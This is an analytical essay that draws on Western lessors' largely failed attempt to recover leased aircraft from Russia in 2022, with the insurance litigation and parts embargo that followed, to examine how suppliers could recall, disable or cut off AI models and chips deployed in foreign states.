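# What recovering leased aircraft from Russia teaches about revoking deployed AI models

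## What it means to revoke an AI model that is already in use

Revoking a technology means ending a recipient's ability to use it after delivery. Banks do this when they repossess a car, and software companies do it when they close the account of a customer who has stopped paying. In such cases, courts and ultimately the police can enforce the supplier's claim. The supplier cannot rely on that enforcement when the recipient is a state, or a company under a state's protection, and the state has decided to keep the technology. Western leasing companies faced this problem in 2022, when they demanded several hundred aircraft back from Russia and did not get most of them back.

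Suppliers of artificial intelligence could end up in the same position as the aircraft lessors, because they now place a good deal of it abroad. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) identifies 25 countries where Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, had led or supported the building of "AI factories", data centres that it designs as a complete package. The paper also identifies 18 national partnerships with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Buyers worry that a supplier could cut off their access. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, which sells an alternative to renting, told Fortune (2026) that renting AI from someone else is "a national security risk". Suppliers, and the governments directing them, worry about whether they could take the capability back or switch it off if a recipient state turned hostile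 or broke the terms of the deal.

### Weights, chips and inference

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls them essentially the "knowledge" of the model.

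When training ends, the weights sit in a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying the file costs next to nothing. The copy is exact, so it works as well as the original, and neither wears out.

The file does nothing until someone runs it. Running a trained model is called inference. A computer takes an input, such as a question, performs an enormous number of multiplications using the weights, and produces an answer. Ordinary processors are too slow to do this with large models, so operators use graphics processing units, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. A single server with eight recent chips can hold a one-terabyte model in memory and answer a modest number of users. Serving a whole civil service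 or an army takes thousands of such servers. A state with the weights and a few chips can therefore use the model's full ability, but only for a small number of users.

Chips are also much easier to track than model weights. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make computing power a good target for control: outsiders can detect it, because large data centres use a lot of electricity; sellers can exclude buyers from it; and regulators can count it. Weights are much harder to control. Models are almost always transferred in intangible form, as SIPRI points out, and export authorities find these transfers far harder to detect than a crate at a port.

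### Four ways to deploy a model abroad

How much control a supplier keeps depends first on whose computers hold the weights. It keeps the most when it hosts the model in its own country, because the recipient never receives the model. Users send requests and get answers over the internet through an interface called an API. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor usage, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access, or discontinue the model. The US government relied on this control in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models (Chavez, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, 2026).

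A supplier may instead run a data centre on the recipient's soil. The largest example is the campus that the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 will build the campus and operate it with American companies, and the partners will reserve its computing power for American hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The supplier's staff can still close an account from another country, but the host government has authority over the land, the power lines and the guards.

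Location can also expose machines to attack. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the planned campus over several sites. A supplier with machines abroad depends on its host to protect them and would also need the host's permission to remove them.

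This arrangement and the next overlap. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud outright through German subsidiaries, but staff who live in the EU operate it. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in France, the companies S3NS and Bleu go further and run clouds themselves on technology from Google and Microsoft. Once local staff hold the administrator accounts, a foreign supplier can no longer simply log in and shut the system down, though it may still control the updates.

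When the weights are on the recipient's own machines, the supplier licenses the file and the recipient runs it. The closest products on the market are the disconnected clouds that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to defence and intelligence customers. These run on the customer's premises under security-cleared local staff, in some cases with no link to the internet. Customers choose them partly to guard against a "kill switch", although Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that all of them are as independent as the label suggests. The supplier loses much of its control. Ansari rates denying cloud access as a measure that providers can deploy today and already use widely, but notes that it does not reach computers on a customer's own premises. The supplier still has its contract, its updates, and any lock it built in before delivery.

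An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can undo the release. Websites that host open-weight models can take them down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but takedowns don't remove the copies that other people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

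### Recall, disablement, degradation and cut-off

Revocation takes four forms. Recall means getting the item back. Disablement means making it stop working while the recipient still has it. Degradation means withholding parts, repairs or updates, so the item gradually becomes less useful. A cut-off means ending a service the recipient uses continuously, which takes effect at once without changing anything the recipient has.

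Legal and political usage often treats recall, disablement and degradation as the same thing. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "recall" as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. That makes sense for a regulator who wants a dangerous product out of use and doesn't care how. Chavez similarly uses "kill switch" for any move that disables or degrades a system by cutting off the access or updates it needs. But the differences matter a great deal when a state refuses to cooperate. A recall requires somebody on the spot to hand the item over. Disablement can work from a distance, but only if the supplier built a lock into the item before it left. Degradation takes time, and it fails if the recipient finds another source of parts.

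American commercial law distinguishes more clearly between repossessing equipment and disabling it. *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, section 9-609 of New York's commercial code, allows a lender whose borrower defaults to take possession of the collateral or to "render equipment unusable" where it stands. The lender may do either without going to court, provided that it proceeds "without breach of the peace". A lender facing a government cannot repossess equipment this way, since the government decides who may enter the building, but disabling equipment remotely does not require entry.

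Recall also works poorly for model weights. The supplier already has the file, so it gains nothing from getting it back. It wants proof that no copy remains, and returning the file doesn't prove this because the recipient may have kept another copy. In practice, a supplier that recalls a model gets only a promise to delete it.

### Four questions about any delivered item

Which of these forms a supplier could carry out depends on where the item is, who holds its keys, what the supplier must keep providing for it to work, and whether the recipient can copy it or replace it with something nearly as good. The keys are the passwords and cryptographic codes needed to start the machine or open the file.

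| Deployment | Where is it? | Who holds the keys? | What must the supplier keep providing? | Can the recipient copy or replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Supplier's country | Supplier | Every single answer | No copy of the weights; another model may do |
| Supplier-run data centre abroad | Recipient's soil | Supplier's staff | Operation, accounts, updates | A copy only after seizing the machines and defeating any encryption |
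| Weights on the recipient's machines | Recipient's buildings | Recipient, unless the supplier built in a lock | Updates and spare hardware | Weights yes, if it can read them; chips no |
| Open weights | Anywhere | Nobody needs any | Nothing | Anyone can copy them |

Replacement deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a supplier that succeeds on the other three questions can still fail if the user has a good substitute. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap can be smaller on particular tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of practical biological knowledge from August 2025, in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. One test is weak evidence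 of general parity, and a lag of months matters more to a military cyber unit than to a tax office. But a state that loses access to a foreign model still has the best open model that its chips can run.

### How far the aircraft comparison goes

Leased aircraft are a good comparison because the leasing companies had title and contracts while Russia had the machines, which is roughly the position a model supplier and a defiant state would be in. But an aircraft is a single object, so an owner who recovers it deprives the airline of it. It also needs parts, and on international routes it has to land at foreign airports, where a creditor may be able to seize it. Model weights need no parts or landing rights, and copies work as well as the original, so recovering one copy does not remove the others. A leasing company whose aircraft stays in Russia no longer has the aircraft, while a supplier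 whose model stays abroad still has the model and has lost only its control over who else uses it. Chips fall between aircraft and weights. They break and age, and the buyer cannot duplicate them; Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make advanced chips as of 2023. But unlike an airliner, a chip can do all its work without leaving the country.

### A state that keeps 100,000 chips and a model

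Suppose a state buys 100,000 AI chips and a licence to run a leading model on them, and installs the weights in its own data centres. If each chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the chips need 200 megawatts, the same as the capacity due to open first at the Abu Dhabi campus. The sale comes with conditions, as real sales do. The UAE, for example, agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, as The Straits Times reports. Two years later, the supplier's government concludes that the state has broken the conditions and demands that it give up both the chips and the model, but the state refuses.

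The supplier has a weaker legal position than the aircraft lessors did, because the state bought the chips and owns them. For the hardware, the supplier can complain only that the state broke a contract or export licence terms. The supplier still owns the rights to the model, but the file is in a guarded building abroad.

The state also needs little from the supplier day to day. The chips will run for anyone who supplies electricity, unless their designer made them stop without a regularly renewed licence. Ansari classes that mechanism as still requiring research and development. Without updates the model will fall behind newer ones, but it will still answer questions as well as it did on the day of the demand. If the state's engineers can read the weights, they can also make as many copies as they like before anyone tries to stop them.

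The purchase included both model weights and chips, and disabling one would leave the other usable. If the supplier somehow made the weights unreadable, the state could load an open model onto the same 100,000 chips and lose perhaps a year of progress. If the supplier disabled 99,000 of the chips, the remaining thousand would still fill 125 eight-chip servers, enough to run the licensed model for an intelligence service if not for the whole population. Disabling every chip would stop both the licensed model and any open substitute in those data centres, but a copy of the weights could still run on somebody else's chips in a third country.

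## How lessors tried to recall their aircraft, and who paid for those that stayed

In an aircraft lease, the lessor owns the aircraft and an airline pays rent to fly it for a number of years. In February 2022, lessors from the EU, Britain and the United States owned 84 of the 108 aircraft at S7, Russia's largest private airline, and 50 of the 53 at its rival Ural. Recovering them all would have left Ural with three aircraft. These figures come from *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the English High Court judgment in the main insurance dispute that followed.

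### What the lessors could rely on

A lease lists events of default, such as missed rent, lapsed insurance or a change in the law that makes the lease illegal. After a default, the lessor may terminate the lease and order the airline to ground the aircraft or fly it to an airport the lessor chooses. Airlines usually obey, because they want to lease again or fear a court that could seize their assets. But a flight to return the aircraft needs a crew, fuel and permission to depart, and the lessor controlled none of these in Moscow.

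Many lessors had kept their aircraft off the Russian register, and much of the Russian fleet was registered in Bermuda, a British territory, or in Ireland. Under international rules, an aircraft can be registered in only one country at a time, and that country certifies that it is fit to fly. Officials in Bermuda and Ireland could therefore suspend an aircraft's airworthiness certificate without asking Russia. The aircraft could then no longer lawfully fly abroad, but the officials could not make anyone in Russia ground it.

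The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty that Russia joined in 2011, aims to make repossession predictable. It created an international registry of claims on aircraft and gives creditors standard remedies when an airline defaults. Its most practical tool is a form called the irrevocable deregistration and export request authorisation, or IDERA. The airline signs it at the start of the lease and cannot withdraw its consent. If the airline defaults, the lessor can take the form to the aviation authority where the aircraft is registered and request its deregistration and export. Bermuda could deregister a Bermuda-registered jet parked in Yekaterinburg, but the export depended on Russian officials.

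Money held outside Russia was easier to reach. Lessors take deposits, often as letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay on demand. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, collected $47 million from letters of credit in the last quarter of 2022, according to the International Chamber of Commerce, although the banks disputed some of what it claimed. That sum is small compared with the $2.7 billion that AerCap charged against its results that year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case*. Insurance was the only remaining protection that could cover much of the loss.

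### From the invasion to the export ban

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the United States tightened its export controls on aircraft and parts the same day. On 25 February the EU banned the supply of aviation goods to Russia but gave lessors until 28 March to wind up existing leases. Russia blocked the aircraft from leaving in less than two weeks, according to Butcher's chronology.

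AerCap began recalling its aircraft on Saturday 26 February, when it asked more than a dozen Russian airlines to move them to France, Spain or Ireland. That day, Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, a former head of the state-controlled airline Aeroflot, met airline representatives in Moscow. Tatiana Fileva, who ran S7 at the time, later told the Russian edition of Forbes that everyone at the meeting was confused and that the decisions came afterwards.

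On 27 February AerCap declared two cargo airlines, AirBridgeCargo and Atran, in default and told them to fly their aircraft out of Russia. That day the Russian press reported a warning from the Prosecutor General that anyone who gave a foreign state or organisation financial, technical or other help against Russia's security could face a treason charge and up to 20 years in prison. Airline managers had reason to consider whether complying with a lessor's request would count as such help.

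Britain imposed its own sanctions on 1 March, with no wind-down period. The European Commission confirmed to AerCap by letter that the EU ban covered leasing. AerCap forwarded the letter to its lessees and again asked them to return the aircraft.

Over the next three days Russia's aviation agency, FATA, sent the airlines several telegrams. On 2 March it gave them until noon to report any demands from lessors. On 3 March it advised them not to suspend flights without its confirmation, even if a foreign registry had cancelled an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. On 4 March one of its regional heads told airlines to apply urgently to put their foreign-registered aircraft on the Russian register. The same day the agency called for "special control" over the archives of technical records, which a lessor needs to lease or sell an aircraft again. The telegrams' legal force was doubtful. A channel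 that publishes leaked aviation documents reported on 5 March that the transport ministry's own lawyers did not regard them as regulatory acts.

AerCap sent termination notices over the same days. It started on 2 March with aircraft outside Russia, and recovered twelve of them. On 4 March it ended most of its remaining leases, including those with Aeroflot, S7 and Ural.

By then the Russian authorities had understood that a lessor's best chance of recovering an aircraft was to seize it at a foreign airport. On 5 March FATA advised airlines with foreign-registered leased aircraft to stop carrying passengers and cargo out of Russia from 6 March, and back into Russia from 8 March. It cited a "high risk of detention or arrest" abroad. Aeroflot and the main charter airlines announced the same day that they would suspend foreign flights.

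President Putin signed a decree on 8 March that provided for bans on exporting listed goods. The government's Resolution 311, issued on 9 March and effective the next day, put aircraft and aircraft engines on the list. The customs service had to enforce the ban, with support from the border guards and the National Guard. Aircraft could still go to Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan with a permit from the transport ministry. The resolution also exempted vehicles engaged in international transport, which could arguably include an airliner on a flight abroad. In May the government removed that exemption for aircraft being returned to lessors from countries it considered unfriendly.

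The airlines now could not return the aircraft, and soon they could not lawfully fly them either, because Bermuda suspended its airworthiness certificates for aircraft operating in Russia on 12 March. Two days later Putin signed Federal Law 56-FZ, which let FATA issue its own certificates. Resolution 411 set out how to enter leased aircraft in the Russian register without requiring the lessor's consent or proof that the old registry had released them, so a lessor's IDERA had no effect in Russia. Resolution 412 set rules for how airlines performed their foreign leases and made any export of the aircraft subject to the decree of 8 March.

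Savelyev told a parliamentary committee on 22 March that the authorities had already moved almost 800 aircraft to the Russian register. He said Western maintenance workshops would not release a Russian aircraft "due to the fact that we took someone else's property".

### Which aircraft got out

Some aircraft left Russia in the first days of March, and others reached a foreign airport but then went back. Butcher's chronology is a summary and omits some cases, but it records both failures and successes, which allows a rough test of why some recoveries succeeded and others failed. The numbers in the table are manufacturers' serial numbers. The lessor was AerCap, except for the three aircraft marked DAE, which belonged to Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, and the last two, which S7 had leased.

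| Aircraft | Airline | Where it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2243 | Aurora | Taiwan, for maintenance | AerCap recovered it |
| 28247 | Nordwind | Turkey, since before the invasion | AerCap stopped it from leaving on 2 March and recovered it |
| 32714 | Blue Connect | Dominican Republic | AerCap tried to ground it on 2 March, but it departed |
| 32729 | Azur | Dominican Republic | AerCap failed to stop it on 3 March; it flew to Russia, then to Egypt on 7 March, and AerCap recovered it |
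| 34970 and 32707 | Royal Flight | Flew from Russia to Turkey on 3 and 7 March | AerCap recovered both |
| 1360 | Nordwind | Flew from Russia to Turkey on 6 March | AerCap recovered it |
| 28834 and 28835 | Royal Flight/Blue Connect | Flew from Russia to Egypt on 7 March | AerCap recovered both |
| 40233 (DAE) | Nordwind | Turkey on 7 March | It flew back to Russia the same day |
| 37136 (DAE) | Nordwind | Flew from Russia to Mexico City on 8 March | DAE recovered it |
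| 32639 (DAE) | Nordwind | Flew from Russia to Hong Kong on 8 March | It flew back, reaching Russia on 10 March |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s | S7 | Grounded inside Russia | S7 returned them after an eight-month process |

Lessors clearly had a better chance of recovering aircraft that were outside Russia. Aurora, an airline owned by the regions of Russia's Far East, had no obvious reason to cooperate with an Irish lessor, but its aircraft was in Taiwan for maintenance, and AerCap got it back. According to Savelyev, about a quarter of the aircraft that Russia lost had been abroad for maintenance.

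Title and a termination notice do not stop an aircraft that has a crew on board and clearance to leave. AerCap tried and failed to hold two aircraft in the Dominican Republic. DAE had terminated the leases on all three of its Nordwind aircraft in the table before they landed abroad, but it recovered only the one in Mexico City. For a lessor to recover an aircraft, either the airline has to give it up or somebody at the airport has to hold it there. Savelyev complained that Turkey, Azerbaijan and Armenia, which he counted as friendly countries, had "hampered" Russia in this way.

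The airline's own attitude probably explains much of the rest. Seven aircraft in the table flew out of Russia between 3 and 8 March and ended up with their lessors. All seven came from Nordwind, Azur, or Royal Flight and its sister airline Blue Connect, holiday charter airlines that Butcher groups together because of their Turkish connections. These airlines held only about a quarter of the aircraft that EU, British and American lessors had placed with the airlines he describes (94 of 355, adding up his figures). Nordwind's founder owns hotels in Turkey and elsewhere, and another Turkish businessman owned Royal Flight and Blue Connect. Owners with property and customers abroad have more to fear from a foreign creditor than an owner such as a Siberian regional government does.

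Another possible explanation is that charter airlines fly abroad more. S7 carried at least ten domestic passengers for every international one, so lessors had fewer chances to recover its aircraft abroad. But six of the seven aircraft left Russia on or after 6 March, when FATA had already advised airlines to stop taking passengers out. They may have gone to collect stranded tourists, or their operators may have been quietly handing them back. Savelyev thought some airlines had done the latter, and told parliament in 2023 that many "were compelled or agreed to hand over their planes".

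The Azur aircraft is the most suggestive case. AerCap failed to recover it in the Dominican Republic, and it flew home, then left again for Egypt four days later. An airline determined to keep it could have left it parked in Russia. However, Nordwind lost some aircraft abroad and brought others home in the same week, so the Turkish connection is at most a tendency.

After 10 March, an airline in Russia that was willing to return its aircraft could do very little. S7 had two 737 MAX 8s it could not use because Russia did not allow the type to fly, but getting permission to return them still took eight months. Fileva said that the government and other authorities decided which aircraft left the country, and that airlines could help with the paperwork "if they are told to do it".

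### How many came back

Published counts of the aircraft vary widely, mostly because they cover different groups. Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) gives the most useful series, drawn from the Russian business daily Vedomosti. Russian airlines had 515 leased aircraft when the lessors demanded them back. Some were then seized abroad, and the airlines returned or bought others, which left 407. Between 2022 and 2025 the airlines settled the lessors' claims on 204 of these. The other 203 have no such settlement, although some of their owners have since collected from Western insurers.

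In March 2022 Savelyev put the number of aircraft lost abroad at 78, and a year later he put it at 75. The drop from 515 to 407 is 108 aircraft, so if all of Savelyev's losses were among the 515, about 30 more must have left the count through agreed returns or early purchases. This fits Vedomosti's account, but Savelyev may have been counting a different fleet, since he also said that foreigners had wanted to take 595 aircraft.

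Larger totals usually include lessors from countries that imposed no sanctions. A Russian government programme of June 2022 mentions about 700 passenger aircraft leased from foreign lessors. Including these other lessors makes a large difference for Aeroflot, which in Butcher's breakdown had 29 aircraft from EU, British and American lessors and 58 from other foreign ones. Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* puts the total insurance loss at over 400 aircraft worth more than $10 billion, which is close to Vedomosti's count of 407. The London judgment covers 147 aircraft, including three that DAE had already recovered.

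The recall mostly failed. On the most favourable figures, seizures and recoveries abroad took back 78 of 515 aircraft (15 per cent), and on Savelyev's later figures, 75 of 595 (13 per cent). The 204 settlements do not raise that share, because the settled aircraft stayed where they were.

Russia has no plans to return the remaining aircraft. In November 2026 its transport ministry proposed extending the special regime under Resolution 412 to the end of 2028, with the stated aim of protecting companies from the actions of "unfriendly countries". According to Meduza, the regime was first due to expire at the end of 2024, and the government later extended it to the end of 2026. The dates Butcher lists are for a separate measure, the export ban in Resolution 311, which keeps the same aircraft in Russia. That ban was extended from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, and then to the end of 2025.

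### How Russia bought what it had kept

Russian officials wanted to buy the aircraft from the start. Savelyev complained in March 2022 that the lessors refused to sell. Airlines kept paying rent in roubles into restricted accounts at the central bank. In August 2022 the transport ministry asked the 20 largest airlines which aircraft they wanted to buy, with the prospect of 15-year loans at 1.5 per cent from the National Wealth Fund. By March 2023 the government had set aside about 300 billion roubles.

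The purchases took the form of insurance settlements. Each airline had insured its leased aircraft with a Russian insurer, as Russian law requires. The lessors had claims under those policies, and the Russian side paid the lessors to settle them. *Seized but Not Lost*, an analysis by the credit-rating agency KBRA, dates the first settlements involving the Russian insurer NSK to 2023.

AerCap reached six of these settlements between August and December of that year, for a total of $1.3 billion. About half came from one settlement of $645 million for 17 jets and five engines. DAE received $119 million for its aircraft at Aeroflot. Tobin and Cohn (2024) reported in *UK Court Rules That $10 Billion Jet Dispute Should Be Heard* that by March 2024 lessors suing in London had settled over more than 100 jets for more than $2.5 billion, and that ownership of those jets had passed to Russian airlines.

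That is roughly $25 million a jet. The airline got an aircraft that its former owner would no longer try to seize at a foreign airport, and the lessor gave up the title it had relied on when demanding the aircraft back.

Western governments had a say in these settlements because their sanctions restricted dealings with Russian airlines. The US Commerce and Treasury departments approved a later one, according to Aviation News Online's *AerCap receives EUR112 million insurance payout for aircraft stranded in Russia*. AerCap warned that it might not get the approvals and funding for further settlements.

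### The London ruling

The lessors also claimed on their own insurance policies. These included "contingent" cover, which broadly pays when the owner can't recover under the airline's insurance. The cover was split between all-risks and war-risks insurers. All-risks insurers pay for any loss whose cause the policy doesn't exclude. War-risks insurers pay for losses from specific excluded causes, including seizure, restraint or detention by a government.

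Which insurers had to pay depended on why the aircraft were lost. The all-risks insurers were liable if the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and the war-risks insurers were liable if the Russian government had kept them. AerCap argued mainly for the commercial explanation. Its war-risks cover was limited to $1.2 billion, and it was seeking roughly $2 billion under its all-risks cover, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

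Butcher ruled on 11 June 2025, after a five-month trial, that the Russian government had caused the loss and that sanctions did not prevent Western insurers from paying. The High Court's official summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), dates the loss to 10 March 2022, the day the export ban took effect. Clifford Chance, which acted for DAE, describes the cause in its *Client update regarding Russian aviation insurance judgment* (2025) as detention or restraint by the government "rather than the conduct of the Russian airlines". This agrees with Fileva's account of who decided which aircraft could leave.

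The exact date mattered because insurance cover could end during the crisis. Butcher applied a doctrine called the "grip of the peril", under which an insurer must pay for a loss that occurs after the policy ends if the insured danger took hold while the policy was running. Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute* explains that he applied it only to the days from 5 to 10 March. He took 5 March as the start of successive government measures to keep the aircraft.

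Fidelis, one of the main war-risks insurers, had argued that the lessors never bought protection against this event. Insurers sell separate non-repossession insurance for owners who cannot get an aircraft out of a country while the airline keeps using it. The insurers calculated that $100 million of such cover would have cost AerCap about $900,000 a year. The same amount of contingent war-risks cover cost $1,868. Butcher rejected the argument, and AerCap collected on the contingent policy, but the $1,868 premium suggests that nobody had seriously priced the chance of a state keeping a whole fleet.

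The court awarded AerCap $1.035 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines, according to PropertyCasualty360's *UK court permits war risk insurers to appeal Russia jet ruling* (2026). Other lessors settled, including Merx, which reached agreements with all its war-risks insurers except Fidelis. A trial over claims worth about €2.5 billion opened in Dublin in June 2024, and the large lessors Avolon and BOC Aviation later settled there.

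AerCap has now recovered more than the $2.7 billion it wrote off in 2022. AerCap (2025) put the total recovered since 2023 at $2.9 billion in October 2025, and Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss* (2026) put it at $3.0 billion by February 2026. About $1.5 billion arrived during 2025, mainly from the London judgment, according to AerCap (2026). Payments from Russia also continued in the first half of 2026, when a Russian airline and its insurer paid $28 million for two more aircraft, as reported in The Currency's *From Russia with love* (2026). Comparing recoveries with the write-off somewhat overstates how well AerCap did, because it leaves out the rent the aircraft would have earned in the meantime and the cost of years of litigation.

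### Claims that are still open

The award could still shrink, because on 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave the war-risks insurers permission to appeal on every ground they had raised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026), by AerCap's own solicitors, lists the grounds. The insurers argue again that contingent cover should reach no further than the insurance the lease required from the airline. They also dispute that the aircraft were a total loss, partly because the owners had some prospect of disposing of them at market value through a settlement. If that ground succeeds, the buyouts will have weakened the lessors' claim that Russia had deprived them of the aircraft completely. The insurers have not appealed the finding that the government caused the loss, according to Browne Jacobson, so the all-risks insurers are out of the case. The court ordered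 a five-day hearing but had not announced a date by mid-April.

The insurers have also fought over which of them should bear the cost. Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million, and Fidelis had paid AerCap $240 million and Merx around $50 million. Both tried to recover these sums from other war-risks underwriters, which they said should have paid first. The High Court dismissed the claims on 13 May 2026 (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). It held that their payments had not ended the other underwriters' liability, and that any recovery had to go through subrogation, in which an insurer that has paid takes over its customer's claim against someone else.

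A further trial over the airlines' own policies began in London in October 2026. Russian insurers issued those policies, but reinsurers, many of them in London, carry most of the risk. The reinsurers contend that Russian law prevents lessors from claiming directly under insurance the airlines arranged, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*. They had earlier tried to stop the English courts from hearing many of these cases, but another High Court judge rejected that attempt in March 2024, partly because the lessors were very unlikely to get a fair trial in Russia. At that point, the London claims over airline policies covered 208 aircraft, down from 306.

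### Title, possession and payment

The lessors had good title to all these aircraft, and courts outside Russia never seriously doubted it. But the lessors recovered an aircraft only when someone with physical control of it cooperated, such as a foreign airport or a charter airline with interests abroad. Chips kept in a data centre provide far fewer opportunities for this kind of recovery, and the most likely is when the owner sends one abroad for repair.

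Insurance could cover a chip supplier's losses much as it covered AerCap's. But the $3 billion AerCap received did not ground any aircraft in Russia, and part of it was paid in exchange for letting Russian airlines keep them permanently. A leasing company can accept that because it buys aircraft to earn money from them. A government that wants a model back because of what the recipient might do with it would still face the same danger after the insurers paid.

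## What happens when a supplier withholds parts, repairs and updates

Unlike the lessors, the manufacturers could act against Russia's fleet without anyone's cooperation, because an airliner depends on its maker's parts and instructions for as long as it flies. At the start of March 2022 Boeing suspended "parts, maintenance and technical support services" for Russian airlines, as FlightGlobal reported, and Airbus also stopped supplying them. Russian airlines are still flying more than four years later, though with fewer usable aircraft and probably more breakdowns. Some analysts had expected Russian aviation to collapse within weeks.

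### What an airliner needs from abroad

Airlines replace some parts when they break and others on a schedule. Manufacturers set a fixed life, in flights or hours, for certain components, such as the discs that hold an engine's turbine blades. Each flight uses up some of that life, and when it runs out the airline must replace the component, even if it looks sound.

Engines also need overhauls. A workshop removes the engine from the wing, takes it apart, replaces worn parts and runs it on a test stand. Few workshops can overhaul the newest engines, and those that can depend on the engine maker for parts and manuals. Mechanics also take the aircraft out of service roughly every two years for an airframe inspection called a C check, which can last weeks, and do a much deeper inspection every six to twelve years.

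Modern jets also need data. Their engines and flight controls run on software that manufacturers periodically correct, and the navigation database, which holds runways, beacons and routes, is updated every 28 days. Richard Aboulafia, an American aviation consultant, told DW's *Sanctions* (2022) that "you can fake it a lot more easily with older-generation jets." He said the need for data makes Russia's fleet harder to sustain than Iran's, which consists mostly of designs from the 1970s and 1980s.

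Finally, an aircraft needs records that trace each part to an approved maker and show that an authorised workshop signed for each repair. A jet with a part of unknown origin may fly normally, but most foreign regulators won't accept it and few lessors would want it back.

American law extended the cut-off to workshops in other countries. In August 2022 the US Commerce Department listed 25 foreign-built aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of its export rules, which cover foreign products with enough American content. Servicing them in any way was also likely a violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Identifies First Foreign-Produced Commercial Aircraft Exported to Russia* (2022). A mechanic in a neutral country who repaired one could therefore face US penalties.

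### How Russia kept the aircraft flying

Russian airlines began by flying less. Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport handled 605 flights a day in the third week of February 2022 and 333 a month later, according to Aviation Week's *Russian MRO's Downward Race Between Demand and Supply*. Closed airspace and the fear of seizure abroad caused most of that drop, but flying less also slowed the wear on the fleet. Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni (2023), in *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation*, estimated that the fleet was flying almost 28 per cent fewer hours than in 2019. They thought this reduction explained the fleet's survival up to then better than smuggled parts did.

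Airlines everywhere sometimes take a part from one jet to fix another, a practice known as cannibalisation. Russian airlines had reportedly begun doing this with stored aircraft by July 2022, and FATA, the aviation agency, formally permitted it at the end of that year. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of the fleet was involved, though it notes that no precise data exist. Cannibalisation is limited because a donor aircraft can supply each part only once, and its life-limited parts have already used some of their hours.

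It slowed in 2023 because airlines had found other sellers. China had refused to supply parts in March 2022, but dealers in other countries were willing to sell them. "As long as there's money, there's supply," one analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe. According to Fliegerfaust's *Russia revives retired aircraft* (2026), the Finnish broadcaster Yle used customs data in June 2025 to show that Airbus and Boeing parts were still reaching Russia. Repairs were harder to buy than parts. Aeroflot sent an Airbus to Iran for maintenance in 2023, and five months later the work was still unfinished and due to be completed the following March.

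The Russian authorities also changed the rules to allow parts from makers that Boeing and Airbus had not approved, and FATA discussed extending the service lives of old Soviet types such as the An-24. An expert who spoke to Novaya Gazeta Europe said the agency kept lowering its standards because "there would be no planes to fly otherwise". Lessors and foreign regulators would object to such changes, but they could not prevent them once the aircraft were on the Russian register and flew mostly within Russia.

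Russia has had the least success with building replacement aircraft. By August 2025, its factories had delivered one of the 15 airliners planned for that year, and only 13 new ones since 2021, according to Reuters figures that Fliegerfaust cites. The state has instead restored retired aircraft, including Tupolev Tu-204s. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia asked Vietnam to lease it airliners with crews and maintenance. These would also be Airbus or Boeing jets, so the Vietnamese airlines would risk American sanctions.

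### How far the fleet has shrunk

Cirium, an aviation data company, counted 544 Airbus and Boeing jets in service with Russian airlines in 2022 and 467 a year later, according to Espreso's *Russians continue to use Airbus and Boeing planes despite sanctions* (2023), which relays a Bloomberg report. That is a fall of 14 per cent. According to Cirium's *Russia/Ukraine fleet data update*, the company checks every Russian-operated aircraft daily, treats it as inactive after seven days without flying, and counts it as in service again when it makes a series of flights. The figures therefore show how many jets were flying but not what condition they were in.

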